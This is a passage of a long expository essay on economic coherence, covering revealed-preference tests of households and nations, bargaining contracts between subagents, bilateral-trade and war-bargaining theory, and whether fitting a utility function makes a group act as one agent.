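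They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate by following private signals, and each does best by obeying her own signal if the others obey theirs. With traffic lights, for example, a driver does best by going on green and stopping on red if other drivers do the same. In *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, Nau (2025) concludes that correlated equilibrium is more fundamental to game theory than the better-known Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently.

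Players can be jointly coherent without wanting the same thing or achieving what they would all prefer. The two hospitals deciding whether to poach each other's nurses are an example. A hospital that holds back runs one programme fewer than it would by poaching, whatever the other does, so it has accepted a bet that is certain to lose it one programme. If both hold back, the outsider can collect from both.

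The only jointly coherent outcome is for both hospitals to poach. Nobody can then use them as a money pump, but both would be better off if they could agree to stop poaching. Players who satisfy joint coherence act as if they agreed about the probabilities of everyone's moves, but each pursues only her own payoff.

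## What do the recorded choices of households, nations and governments show?

Consistent buyers can produce almost any pattern of total demand, so theory alone can't tell us whether a particular group's choices fit a utility function. Economists have tested receipts, family budgets and national accounts, usually with GARP, the exact test of whether some utility function fits a record of purchases. The results for ordinary buyers provide a baseline for judging groups.

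### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues studied 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They totaled each household's purchases of each food brand for every four-week period, which gave 26 bundles per household, and looked for contradictions among two, three or four bundles at a time. They found at least one contradiction in 396 households, or about 80%.

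Most of the contradictions were small. The money pump index, the share of spending a trader could extract, was typically about 6%. The average household spent $213 a month on food, so 6% comes to about $12.80. Afriat's efficiency index averaged about 0.98.

Some of these households may not have contradicted themselves. The researchers used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less because they had coupons. Echenique and colleagues calculated how large a contradiction such pricing errors could create, assuming that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period. The errors could explain every contradiction they found. Even when they assumed errors only a fifth as large, they could rule out this explanation for only about 5% of the contradictions. They designed the method to be lenient, so it probably counts some real mistakes as pricing errors.

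Changing tastes are another possible cause. If people like ice cream more in summer, their summer and winter purchases should contradict each other more than their winter and spring purchases. But the index averaged 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring.

The researchers also simulated households that divided the same budgets among goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP, about a hundredth of the number of real households that did. A buyer can pass GARP without thinking about prices, because someone who decides how much money to spend on coffee without looking at the price still gets less coffee when the price is high, much as a careful shopper would.

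Larger households contradicted themselves less than smaller ones, and the difference held for households with more than four members after the researchers allowed for income, age and education. We would expect the opposite if disagreements within families caused most of the contradictions. One person may do all the shopping in a large family, or the members' whims may partly cancel out.

### Why nations pass

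Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, applied GARP to postwar American consumption as if one shopper had bought everything, and the data satisfied it. The test was probably much easier to pass with national data than with household data, since it would be surprising if Americans were more consistent together than most households are separately.

Suppose bread and cheese both cost £1 in the first year, and a country spends £100. In the second year, bread costs £1.02, cheese costs 98p, and the country spends £104. If it buys only bread, it gets about 102 loaves, which would have cost about £102 in the first year. Any other way of spending the £104 buys a bundle that would have cost more. The country couldn't have afforded any of these bundles in the first year, so its first purchase can't reveal a preference over its second. The two purchases therefore can't contradict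 each other, even if the country picked the second bundle at random.

The same is true of any two years between which total spending grows by a larger percentage than every price. Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford explain in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference* that national budgets rarely cross, because spending often grows a lot while relative prices change little. The test then has low power, meaning it has little chance of detecting inconsistent behaviour. A more demanding test would compare years in which relative prices changed sharply but people could afford about as much as before.

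They add that a failure would also be hard to interpret. Some households might be inconsistent, or they might all be consistent but have different tastes, like Rhoda and Len, whose combined purchases of rice and lentils failed GARP.

Choosing a narrower set of goods doesn't necessarily help. Alston and Chalfant (1992), in *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, tested data on how much beef, lamb, pork and chicken the average Australian ate in each of 75 quarters from 1970 to 1988. The data passed. But suppose people bought only beef and chicken, and spent the same total every year. They could then contradict themselves only by buying more of a meat after its price had risen. In most countries, chicken became cheaper and people ate more of it. If many of them had also come to like beef less, the test couldn't have detected that change in taste. Adding other meats makes a contradiction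 possible, though not necessarily likely.

Alston and Chalfant had earlier tried to make more bundles comparable by removing the effect of growth in spending. To do this, they had to assume that when people spend 1% more on meat, they buy 1% more of each kind. This assumption gives up some of GARP's main advantage, which is that economists can use it without assuming how demand responds to income.

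Longer accounting periods also make the test less demanding. Thirty years of data contain 435 pairs of years but 7,140 pairs of quarters, and annual totals hide changes in prices and spending within each year. *Revealed Preference and Time Series Analyses of U.S. Macroeconomic Aggregates* (2004), a doctoral dissertation from North Carolina State University, confirmed that adding up data over longer periods reduces the power of GARP tests. It also repeated Varian's tests on American accounts compiled by older and newer methods, and found that the change of method affected earlier conclusions about whether the data satisfied GARP. Whether a country's choices appear consistent therefore depends partly on how its statisticians define and measure consumption.

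The dissertation then added the value of unpaid work at home, such as cooking and childcare, and treated time as available for either leisure or this work. As more American women took paid jobs, the average hours of housework changed. The dissertation concluded that this change could be a rational decision by a representative agent, meaning that a utility function could fit the averages. Millions of women deciding separately, as laws and expectations changed, could have produced the same averages. The new data also don't remove the problem of low power.

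### Looking for a representative household

Records of individual households allow a more direct test of whether one consumer could represent them all. *Gorman revisited* (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2013) tested Gorman's condition, under which total demand doesn't depend on who has the money. Earlier researchers had estimated how each household's purchases change with income, which required many statistical assumptions. The paper instead used the Afriat inequalities, in which each household has a number λₜ for the utility an extra pound brings it in period t.

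They proved that if prices never all change by the same percentage, a record fits Gorman's condition exactly when every household satisfies its Afriat inequalities with the same λₜ. Households can have different utility levels, but the value of an extra pound must change over time in the same proportion for all of them.

Rhoda and Len show how this can fail. If we write u₁ and u₂ for the utilities of a shopper's bundles in the two weeks, their inequalities are:

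| | Week 1 prices | Week 2 prices | Together they require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhoda | u₂ − u₁ ≤ 3λ₁ | u₁ − u₂ ≤ −6λ₂ | λ₁ ≥ 2λ₂ |
| Len | u₂ − u₁ ≤ −6λ₁ | u₁ − u₂ ≤ 3λ₂ | λ₂ ≥ 2λ₁ |

An extra pound must be worth at least twice as much to Rhoda in the first week as in the second, and at least twice as much to Len in the second week as in the first. Each is consistent alone, but no single pair of positive values λ₁ and λ₂ works for both.

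Cherchye and colleagues applied the test to 342 Spanish couples, with or without children, in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labour force. Each couple had five quarterly records covering 15 kinds of everyday spending, such as food, petrol and restaurants. Each couple was tested separately, and 326 of them (95%) satisfied the Afriat inequalities. This pass rate is far higher than that of the American grocery shoppers, but a household with five records has far fewer chances to violate the inequalities than one with 26.

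No common set of λs fitted all 326 couples. The researchers then sorted the couples by age, schooling, household size and number of children to see whether similar couples could share a representative. Of the resulting 52 groups, 34 contained more than one household, and all 34 failed, including six that contained only two. The researchers then used a computer to look for the smallest number of groups that would each pass, regardless of what the households had in common. That number was between 90 and 103, which means fewer than four households per group on average. The largest group they could construct had 19 households.

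They take this as evidence against a representative agent, or even a small number of them. It is strong evidence against one who would still represent the couples after any redistribution of their income. But it doesn't show that the couples' actual total purchases would fail GARP. The total passes if a common set of λs fits every household, because adding up the households' inequalities gives the inequalities for the total. It can also pass without a common set, especially if there are few records. The test also makes no allowance for error, so one wrongly recorded purchase could make a pair of similar households fail.

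### Couples and people who live alone

Cherchye and colleagues counted each Spanish couple as one consumer, as economists usually do. They quote Paul Samuelson, who in 1947 teased the "hardy souls" who wanted to look for separate choosers inside the family. Browning and Chiappori (1998) looked for these separate choosers in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*. They assumed nothing about how a couple settles disagreements except that the outcome is efficient, meaning that neither partner could be made better off without making the other worse off.

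If the partners' utilities are concave, an efficient couple maximises a weighted sum μu_A + (1 − μ)u_B, where μ is partner A's weight. The weight can depend on prices and on who earns what. If it never changed, the couple would behave like one person with a single utility function.

Economists can test for this with a property of individual demand called Slutsky symmetry. Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny, and a shopper gets just enough extra money to afford what she bought before. She may still buy less tea and more coffee. If a single utility function describes her, her coffee purchases will change by the same amount as her tea purchases would if the price of coffee had risen by a penny instead and she had been compensated in the same way.

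A couple can violate symmetry because a change in prices may also change which partner has more influence. Browning and Chiappori showed that its compensated responses must take the form

Sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ.

Here, Sᵢⱼ is how much the couple's purchases of good i change when the price of good j rises. The first term is the response with fixed weights, so it is symmetric. In the second term, bⱼ is how far the price rise moves μ, and aᵢ is how much purchases of good i change as μ moves.

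Suppose a rise in the price of tea moves μ by 0.01, and a rise in the price of coffee moves it by 0.02. The shift in influence must then affect every purchase exactly twice as much in the second case, because there is only one balance of influence. The matrix of responses is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank one. This restricts the data only if they cover at least five goods. With fewer, any departure from symmetry can be written this way.

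Browning and Chiappori used several surveys of household spending in Canada. Spending by people who lived alone was compatible with symmetry, but spending by couples was not. Couples' spending also depended on which partner received the income, even when their total income was the same, which a single utility function with fixed weights doesn't allow. The data did not contradict any of the conditions for an efficient couple.

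This fits the idea that couples are two consistent people whose relative influence varies, but doesn't prove it. The condition for couples is easier to satisfy than symmetry. The researchers also had to use surveys of different households to estimate how demand responds to prices, and people who live alone may differ from couples in other ways. Still, the comparison is more informative than a nation passing its test, because the same kind of test gave different results for single people and couples.

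A hidden state affects what the couples buy, as it did in the market where Alice and Bob traded peppers and mushrooms. In a marriage, the hidden state is influence, which is harder to observe than wealth.

### What governments pay for a year of life

Governments rarely buy the same goods repeatedly at different prices, so researchers have mostly compared the cost of achieving one result, such as preventing early deaths, across public decisions. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, adjusted them to common definitions where possible, and calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved.

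Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life. The medians also varied widely:

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment and prevention | $19,000 |
| Reducing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

These figures describe what measures would cost, not what governments chose, and some of the measures may never have been adopted. Tammy Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, therefore gathered annual costs and effects for 185 measures, along with experts' estimates. In an article for the NCPA, an American think tank, Tengs gives the example of controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus, which cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade, or $5.4 million per year of life saved. In 1996,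 Tengs and Graham estimated that spending the same total on the most cost-effective of the 185 measures would prevent about 60,000 more early deaths each year.

Such an estimate probably overstates the gain. If researchers underestimated the costs of some measures, a plan that picks the cheapest-looking ones will include too many of those. Estimates for toxins are especially uncertain, because researchers often have to infer the danger of a small exposure from the effects of much larger ones.

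The figures are also thirty years old, but researchers have since found a similar problem within a single health service. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs the National Health Service should fund. For many years, it usually accepted drugs that cost up to £20,000 or £30,000 per year of healthy life. In 2015, the health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the service's other spending produced an extra year of healthy life for about £13,000. If so, spending £30,000 on a drug that adds one year takes money from care that would have added more than two. This gap is much smaller than the American one, but both prices apply to the same budget.

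A government's choices may still be consistent despite this. Controlling toxins also prevents nonfatal illnesses and protects rivers and wildlife, and many voters think the state should do more about a risk that a factory imposes on its neighbours than about one people choose for themselves. A utility function could include all of this, but to justify the difference between the medians, these considerations would have to make a year of life saved from toxins worth about 147 times as much as one saved by medicine. That ratio isn't inconsistent, but few people would endorse it if asked directly.

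The spread could also come from separate agencies that are each consistent. Suppose an environmental agency adopts every measure that costs up to $5 million per year of life, and a road safety agency adopts every measure that costs up to $100,000. Each may be doing what the law requires, but moving $5 million from the first to the second would lose about one year of life and gain about fifty. The same could be true in England, where NICE approves new drugs but local managers decide what to cut to pay for them.

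The government might not be able to move the money, though. When it orders a phosphorus plant to install filters, the company pays. Cancelling the order would save the company money, but it wouldn't give the road safety agency any. The legislature would have to tax the company and pass the proceeds to the agency, and it might not have the votes.

To show that an agency was inconsistent, we would need to look at its own decisions, as with the hospital that funded an expensive programme and refused to expand a cheaper one. The medians combine measures from many agencies and don't distinguish those adopted from those rejected, so they can't show whether any one agency was inconsistent.

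### Fit and waste

The GARP tests check whether a utility function fits the data. The American and Australian totals fit one, but they could hardly have failed those tests. The Spanish data are evidence against a utility function that ignores who has the money, but not against every function that might fit the total. Neither result shows whether anyone wasted anything.

The American figures on the cost of saving lives are evidence of waste only if we assume that the aim was to save years of life and that the money could have been spent elsewhere. They don't rule out a utility function, since one that gives enough extra weight to controlling toxins would fit the same decisions.

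Only Browning and Chiappori tested for both. No single utility function fitted the Canadian couples' spending, but it showed no sign that they were passing up gains they could have shared.

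## Would capable members bargain until the group acts as one agent?

Nate Soares thinks a group of very capable people would go further than the Canadian couples, finding some way to take every sure gain and then choosing like a single agent. John Wentworth disagreed at first but now partly agrees.

### Two offers the market refuses

Wentworth's case rested on two offers to the market in which Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms. Alice refuses the first, which would take one pepper from her and give Bob two mushrooms. Bob refuses the second, which would take two mushrooms from him and give Alice three peppers. If they had accepted both, Bob would have as many mushrooms as before and Alice would have two more peppers. She could then give him one, leaving each with one more pepper than they started with.

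Wentworth called a system weakly efficient if it can't be exploited, and strongly efficient if it also takes every sure gain. Systems that control valuable resources are weakly efficient because exploitable systems lose their resources to competitors. He saw no similar pressure towards strong efficiency, which he thought is usually lost when several agents combine into a group.

Soares replied that Alice and Bob would accept both offers and share the peppers. He suggested asking whether members as clever as you, and eager to get richer, could find some way to take a gain before concluding that the group must miss it. Wentworth objected that the group can't do whatever raises its total utility, because the units of Alice's and Bob's utilities are arbitrary. Soares agreed that the utility functions alone don't determine what to do, and said that Alice and Bob also need some idea of a fair division.

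An ordinary market may not need both offers. Suppose Alice and Bob each value a mushroom at three peppers. Bob can take the two mushrooms in the first offer and give one to Alice, which more than makes up for the pepper she loses. They should then refuse the second offer, because they would get only three peppers for mushrooms worth six. They gain five peppers' worth this way, but would gain only two by accepting both offers. Whatever the price of a mushroom, the two offers are worth two peppers in total, so at least one is worth accepting. Wentworth's market misses the gain because its traders can veto offers but can't compensate each other. Compensation lets them capture it, but the market's choices will still change if wealth moves between Alice and Bob.

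Soares thinks very capable agents could act as one agent even without compensation. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two offers Alice and Bob receive. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50. But once the coin has landed, one of them has to give up a dollar for nothing. Soares has in mind agents who follow what he calls logical decision theory, which roughly means that they do what the best overall policy requires, even when a particular step leaves them worse off.

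### What each of them conceded

Soares conceded that being unexploitable isn't enough to give a system a utility function, and that he had sometimes failed to distinguish the two. He also accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. His main concern is very powerful AI systems, which he doesn't expect to pass up free resources.

Wentworth now accepts the argument for markets whose members are highly intelligent, but is unsure how far it extends to those with less capable members. He pointed out that a pancreas and a thalamus can't be persuaded to make side deals over ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and Soares agreed about the pancreas. Wentworth still thinks that bacteria, most people and today's financial markets are better described as systems that nobody can money-pump than as single agents.

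He also doubts that a mind that began as a market of weak parts would become a single agent as it grew more intelligent, because the parts might not grow more capable too. If his own values are like such a market, he isn't sure he would want to improve himself by making the parts better at bargaining.

### Trading away a veto

*Why Not Subagents?* develops Soares's reply into an argument about contracts. John and David share a pizza again, this time with the following utilities:

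| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

As before, they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, because John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. Under the proposed contract, each man would give up his veto of that swap. Together they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

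Whether both men gain depends on how often the shop makes each offer. Suppose they start with mushroom on 50 evenings and anchovy on another 50. The shop offers to replace the mushroom with anchovy on 10 evenings, and the anchovy with pepperoni on 40. If both give up their vetoes, David loses 40 anchovy pizzas and gains only 10, so he is worse off.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto, and when they sign the contract, a random draw decides whether David gives up his too. If there is a one-in-four chance that he does, David loses an average of 10 anchovy pizzas and gains 10 from John. The average number of anchovy pizzas therefore stays at 50, and 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni.

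| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total utility | David's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 200 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40 | 20 | 40 | 220 | 180 |
| David gives his up with probability 1/4 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 160 | 210 |

The same method is meant to work whenever a group prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. The members choose the probabilities so that C comes up as often as before, but B sometimes replaces A. Since they all prefer B to A, they all gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members have a reason to keep signing such contracts until no such trio of options is left.

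At that point, a utility function fits the group. If X is unranked against Y, and Y is unranked against Z, then X must also be unranked against Z, or the three would form another such trio. The options therefore fall into classes, and the group doesn't rank options within the same class. Every option in one class beats every option in the next, so an observer can give each class a number.

John and David's contract fits one such function, a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described, which counts John's utility once and David's twice. Mushroom is then worth 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, anchovy 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and pepperoni 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. Because anchovy and pepperoni tie, the pair can decide at random whether to swap one for the other.

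### When John should refuse to sign

Now suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza, and the shop will certainly offer anchovy for it. After that, with probability q, the shop will offer pepperoni, but only in exchange for anchovy. Without a contract they keep the mushroom, which gives John 2 and David 1. If both have given up their vetoes, they take the anchovy and then trade it for pepperoni if the shop offers it. John then expects 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is more than 2 only if q is above one half. David expects 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q, which is more than 1 for any q.

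If q is below one half, randomising can't make the contract worth signing for John. Without the contract they would never have had anchovy, so David has no anchovy pizzas to give up in return for the ones John lets him have. If John gives up his veto with any probability, they will sometimes get anchovy, and too few of those pizzas turn into pepperoni for John to benefit.

The form of the offers also matters. In *Why Not Subagents?* the shop offers a topping in exchange for whatever the pair already has. They could then refuse the anchovy and still swap their mushroom for pepperoni if the shop offered it. John would expect 2 + q without the contract and 1 + 2q with it, so he would never gain by signing in this sequence of offers.

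Members may also disagree about which offers are coming. If John thinks q is 0.4 and David thinks it is 0.6, John expects only 1.8 from the contract and refuses to sign, although David thinks John would get 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. Suppose the utilities are amounts in pounds, and David promises John 50p if the pepperoni never comes. John thinks there is a 60% chance of that, so he values the promise at 30p, which is more than the 20p he expects to lose from the contract. David expects the promise to cost him 20p, and still expects to be £1.20 better off.

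Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a simple version of the idea, not a general proof, and list several other conditions. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David should value a mushroom pizza by what they can trade it for. Its value will fall as the evening goes on, or if they learn that vegetarians are rare. Their contract would then have to be a policy that responds to new information, because a fixed ranking would soon be out of date.

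It is also odd for members to plan ahead when they sign a contract but ignore the future when they veto an offer. Wentworth and Lorell think this could make sense if a designer or evolution set the members' preferences beforehand. Finally, the argument assumes that the bargaining doesn't break down.

Thornley objects that the argument considers only one decision rule, under which a chooser never swaps across a preferential gap. The argument may show that such a chooser can do better, but not that she needs complete preferences to do so. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also rejects the claim that gaps lead to dominated strategies. A single diner who followed its rule could swap mushroom for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. If pepperoni never became available, she would be left with anchovy, which she doesn't rank below mushroom.

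This doesn't help John, who does rank anchovy below mushroom. Like the committee that missed out on the garlic bread, he and David need a way to hold each other to an agreement. Thornley's objection is still a strong reply to the claim that every agent with gaps in its preferences should close them.

### When nobody knows what the other would pay

If John and David could pay each other, they could agree on more contracts. When q is 0.3, for example, John loses 0.4 by signing and David gains 1.7, so David could compensate him. But then David would have a reason to understate how much he likes anchovy. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that even perfectly rational people can miss some of the available gains when they have secrets of this kind.

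In their simplest example, a seller owns an object that a buyer might want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only that the other's value is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. They can bargain by any rules they like, as long as either can refuse to take part and nobody else puts in money.

The buyer values the object more than the seller half the time, by an average of 1/3, so the average possible gain is 1/6. To capture all of it, they need rules under which neither gains by lying. A buyer will understate her value unless her expected gain rises with her value at a rate equal to her chance of getting the object. If trade is fully efficient, a buyer with value v gets the object whenever the seller's value is below v, which has probability v. Her expected gain must therefore be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the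 seller needs an average of 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best they can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This gives an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of what they would gain by trading whenever the buyer's value is higher. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple game that achieves this. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two.

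Suppose the values run from £0 to £1,000. In this game, a seller who values a piano at £400 asks for about £517, and a buyer who values it at £600 offers about £483, so they don't trade and miss a gain of £200. Neither could do better by bargaining more cleverly, because each is already naming the best price given how the other behaves.

Much simpler rules do nearly as well. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) considers a price set in advance that both sides can only accept or reject, so neither has any reason to lie. In this example, a price of 1/2 gives an average gain of 1/8, or 75% of what is possible. Whenever both sides' values come from the same distribution, a price equal to the average of that distribution secures at least half of the possible gain.

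The theorem applies only when the two ranges of values overlap and every value in each range is possible. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. The theorem also assumes that an extra pound is always worth the same to each person. As Garratt points out in a presentation on the theorem, this means the only possible gain comes from getting the object to whoever values it most.

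According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, many economists have shown that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The theorem is therefore a greater problem for couples, coalition governments and pairs of firms than for the large financial markets that first interested Wentworth. Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that many negotiations cover several things at once, such as a set of patents traded between firms, or the wages, benefits and working conditions in a labour contract.

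People can avoid the problem by signing an agreement before they learn their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain that earlier work had found rules that always give the object to whoever values it more, without a subsidy, but that some people who already know their values expect to lose by taking part. If the buyer and seller split the expected gain equally, each expects to gain 1/12 when they sign. A buyer who then learns that the object is worth less than about 0.41 to her expects to lose if she stays. Like the loser of Soares's coin toss, she has to keep an agreement that she would now rather leave.

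### Promises nobody can enforce

John and David's contract has the same weakness. If the draw lets David keep his veto, John's expected total over the 100 evenings is 140, less than the 150 he would have had without a contract. If David has to give it up, his total is 180 instead of 200. Either way, one of them will want to break the contract. Friends may be embarrassed to do that, and a court can stop business partners from doing it, but no court can reliably hold states to their agreements.

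War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of winning a disputed territory, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Any division that gives the first state between 50% and 70% of the territory would be better for both than war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders would fail to reach such a deal, and finds two explanations convincing.

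One reason bargaining can fail is that the parties have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about its own army and had better intelligence on Russian forces. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

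The other explanation is that states can't commit to keeping a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. They can't build trust through repeated dealings either, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed the first time.

A shift in power can make a deal impossible to keep even if both sides know everything. To illustrate Fearon's model, suppose two states share a region that yields £1 billion a year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 70% chance from next year. A war would cost each side £0.5 billion, and the winner would keep the whole region.

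Taking 30% of the income for ever would give the rising state £3 billion and leave its rival £7 billion. Fighting now would give the rising state only £2.5 billion and its rival £6.5 billion. But from next year the rising state can demand 75%, because its rival will then do no better by fighting. Even if the rising state takes nothing this year, the rival can expect only £3.25 billion from peace, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so it attacks. Both would gain if the rising state could bind itself to take only 30%, but nothing will hold it to that once it is stronger.

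Fearon notes that a rising state may sometimes avoid war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, and suggests that rivals could take turns or decide at random. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such disputes are commitment problems too, because a coin toss would settle who gets the throne only if the loser accepted the result.

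Agents of the kind Soares describes might keep their promises without a court. But that helps only if each can tell that the other is such an agent, and a state that intends to cheat will also claim to be one.

### Dividing the gain

If John and David can enforce a contract, they still have to choose the chance that David gives up his veto. At one in eight, all the gain goes to David, and at one in two, it all goes to John. Both gain from any chance in between, but if each holds out for most of the gain, they may not sign a contract. The utility function that fits their contract gives anchovy and pepperoni the same number, so it is compatible with any of these chances and doesn't determine which one they choose.

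Soares suggests that capable agents could rely on shared ideas of fairness. One such rule gives each person a utility halfway between those of the best and worst deals that both would accept. For John and David, that means a 5/16 chance, which gives John 165 and David 207.5. Like multiplying utilities, this rule doesn't require anyone to compare John's units with David's. Soares doesn't think it is much more to expect capable agents to know which rules others will accept as fair.

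A shared rule could prevent much haggling, but the members also need to know how much there is to share. Suppose John claims that mushroom is worth 2.5 to him instead of 2. The contract then seems less attractive to him, so the rule raises to 11/32 the chance that David gives up his veto. By his true utilities, John now gets 167.5, and David gets 206.25. If both men exaggerate enough, no deal will seem worth making.

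Soares's reply works well for members who can check each other's values and rely on each other's promises. Intelligence may help them build the institutions or technology to do this, but doesn't guarantee it, because even very capable members can have private information that the others can't see.

Contracts also take time and money. Somebody has to foresee the likely offers, write down the terms and check that everyone complies. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who might agree on something, and some gains require the agreement of many more than two people. If John and David would each spend more time and money on a contract than it would be worth to them, they are right not to sign it. They waste nothing by declining, but their joint preferences still have gaps, and no utility function over toppings fits them. So a group can do as well as its circumstances allow without acting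 like one agent.

### If there is no representative agent, why isn't somebody rich?

Wentworth and Lorell taunted economists by saying that somebody could get rich by arranging the contracts a market is missing. They expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits ordinary people can see, and selling them.

But most economists who deny that there is a representative agent mean that what a market buys depends on who owns what, as it did with Alice and Bob. They don't mean that people are missing gains from trade. Once Alice and Bob have finished trading peppers and mushrooms, no further swap would benefit both, so a broker has nothing to offer them.

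Where people do miss gains, a broker may not be able to collect them. Insurers and investment banks already earn money by arranging contracts, but they face the same secrets as everyone else. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out a broker's most profitable strategy. In the example with values between 0 and 1, he should arrange a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 1/2 higher than the seller's. He then earns an average of 1/24, a quarter of the possible gain, and leaves half of the gain unrealised. If he arranged every worthwhile sale, he would lose an average of 1/6.

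Timing also limits what brokers can arrange. Investors in complete markets can behave like one agent because they sign contracts before they know who will need the money. Once Alice has become richer than Bob, she has no reason to sign a contract that makes her compensate him. Many people would probably have liked to insure against being born poor, but nobody could have sold them a policy before they were born.

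## Does fitting a utility function make a group an agent?

Suppose John and David sign every pizza contract worth signing, and a utility function then fits all their joint choices. Soares would say that the pair now acts as one agent. But the fact that a utility function fits a system doesn't necessarily mean that the system has an aim.

### A function that fits anything

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that some utility function fits any behaviour at all. For example, the council swapped Ashfield for two other library sites in turn and then got it back, having paid £3,000. An observer can define a utility function that gives 1 to the history that happened and 0 to every other history the council might have had. The council's swaps maximise this function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah with the point and concludes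 that any history of behaviour is consistent with being coherent.

We can fit a utility function to the council even if we know what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose we have a rule for what it would do after every possible series of events. We can give it a point each time it follows the rule, and nothing otherwise. Following the rule then earns the most points over any fixed number of steps, so this function fits too. Shah applies the same construction to a robot that only twitches, which maximises a utility function even though it is hard to think of anything it wants.

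The representation theorems rule out some patterns of choice only if an observer decides what the options are before looking at the choices. If the options are the three sites, the council's swaps are inconsistent, but if they are descriptions like "Ashfield, after giving up Brook Street for £1,000", no option comes up twice, so the swaps can't be inconsistent. Gustafsson's test, whether a rational person could care about the difference, is harder to apply to a council, because somebody first has to decide what a council could care about.

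A utility function is also more useful if it is shorter than the behaviour it describes. Twenty sites form 190 pairs, so a list of which site the council prefers in each pair has 190 entries. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking with 20 entries contains the same information. If they also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, 20 numbers are enough to predict its choice between any two gambles over the sites. The function that gives 1 to whatever happened is no shorter than the behaviour, because we need the whole history to write it down, and we can't use it to predict the council's next decision.

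*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely.

Such a force could act on the council. All three councillors want a library and want to keep the £3,000, so they have a good reason to change the voting rule that cost them the money. That reason comes from what they already wanted, not from a theorem. Somebody must also be able to change the rule. The two hospitals that poach each other's nurses would gain just as much from acting consistently, but they have no common procedure to reform.

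Competition could have a similar effect on firms, but only because firms need money to survive. If survival depended on some other behavior, such as twitching, competition would select for that behavior instead.

### Agents that fit no function

People often have preferences that no utility function fits, and we still call them agents. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes someone choosing between three cars, X, Y and Z:

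| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

Weighing comfort, speed and price takes effort, so a car buyer compares two cars at a time and picks the one that is better on more of the three. She prefers X to Y for its comfort and speed, Y to Z for its comfort and price, and Z to X for its speed and price. Her preferences are circular, so no utility function over cars fits them. But she wants a car, knows the facts about each one, and can act on what she knows.

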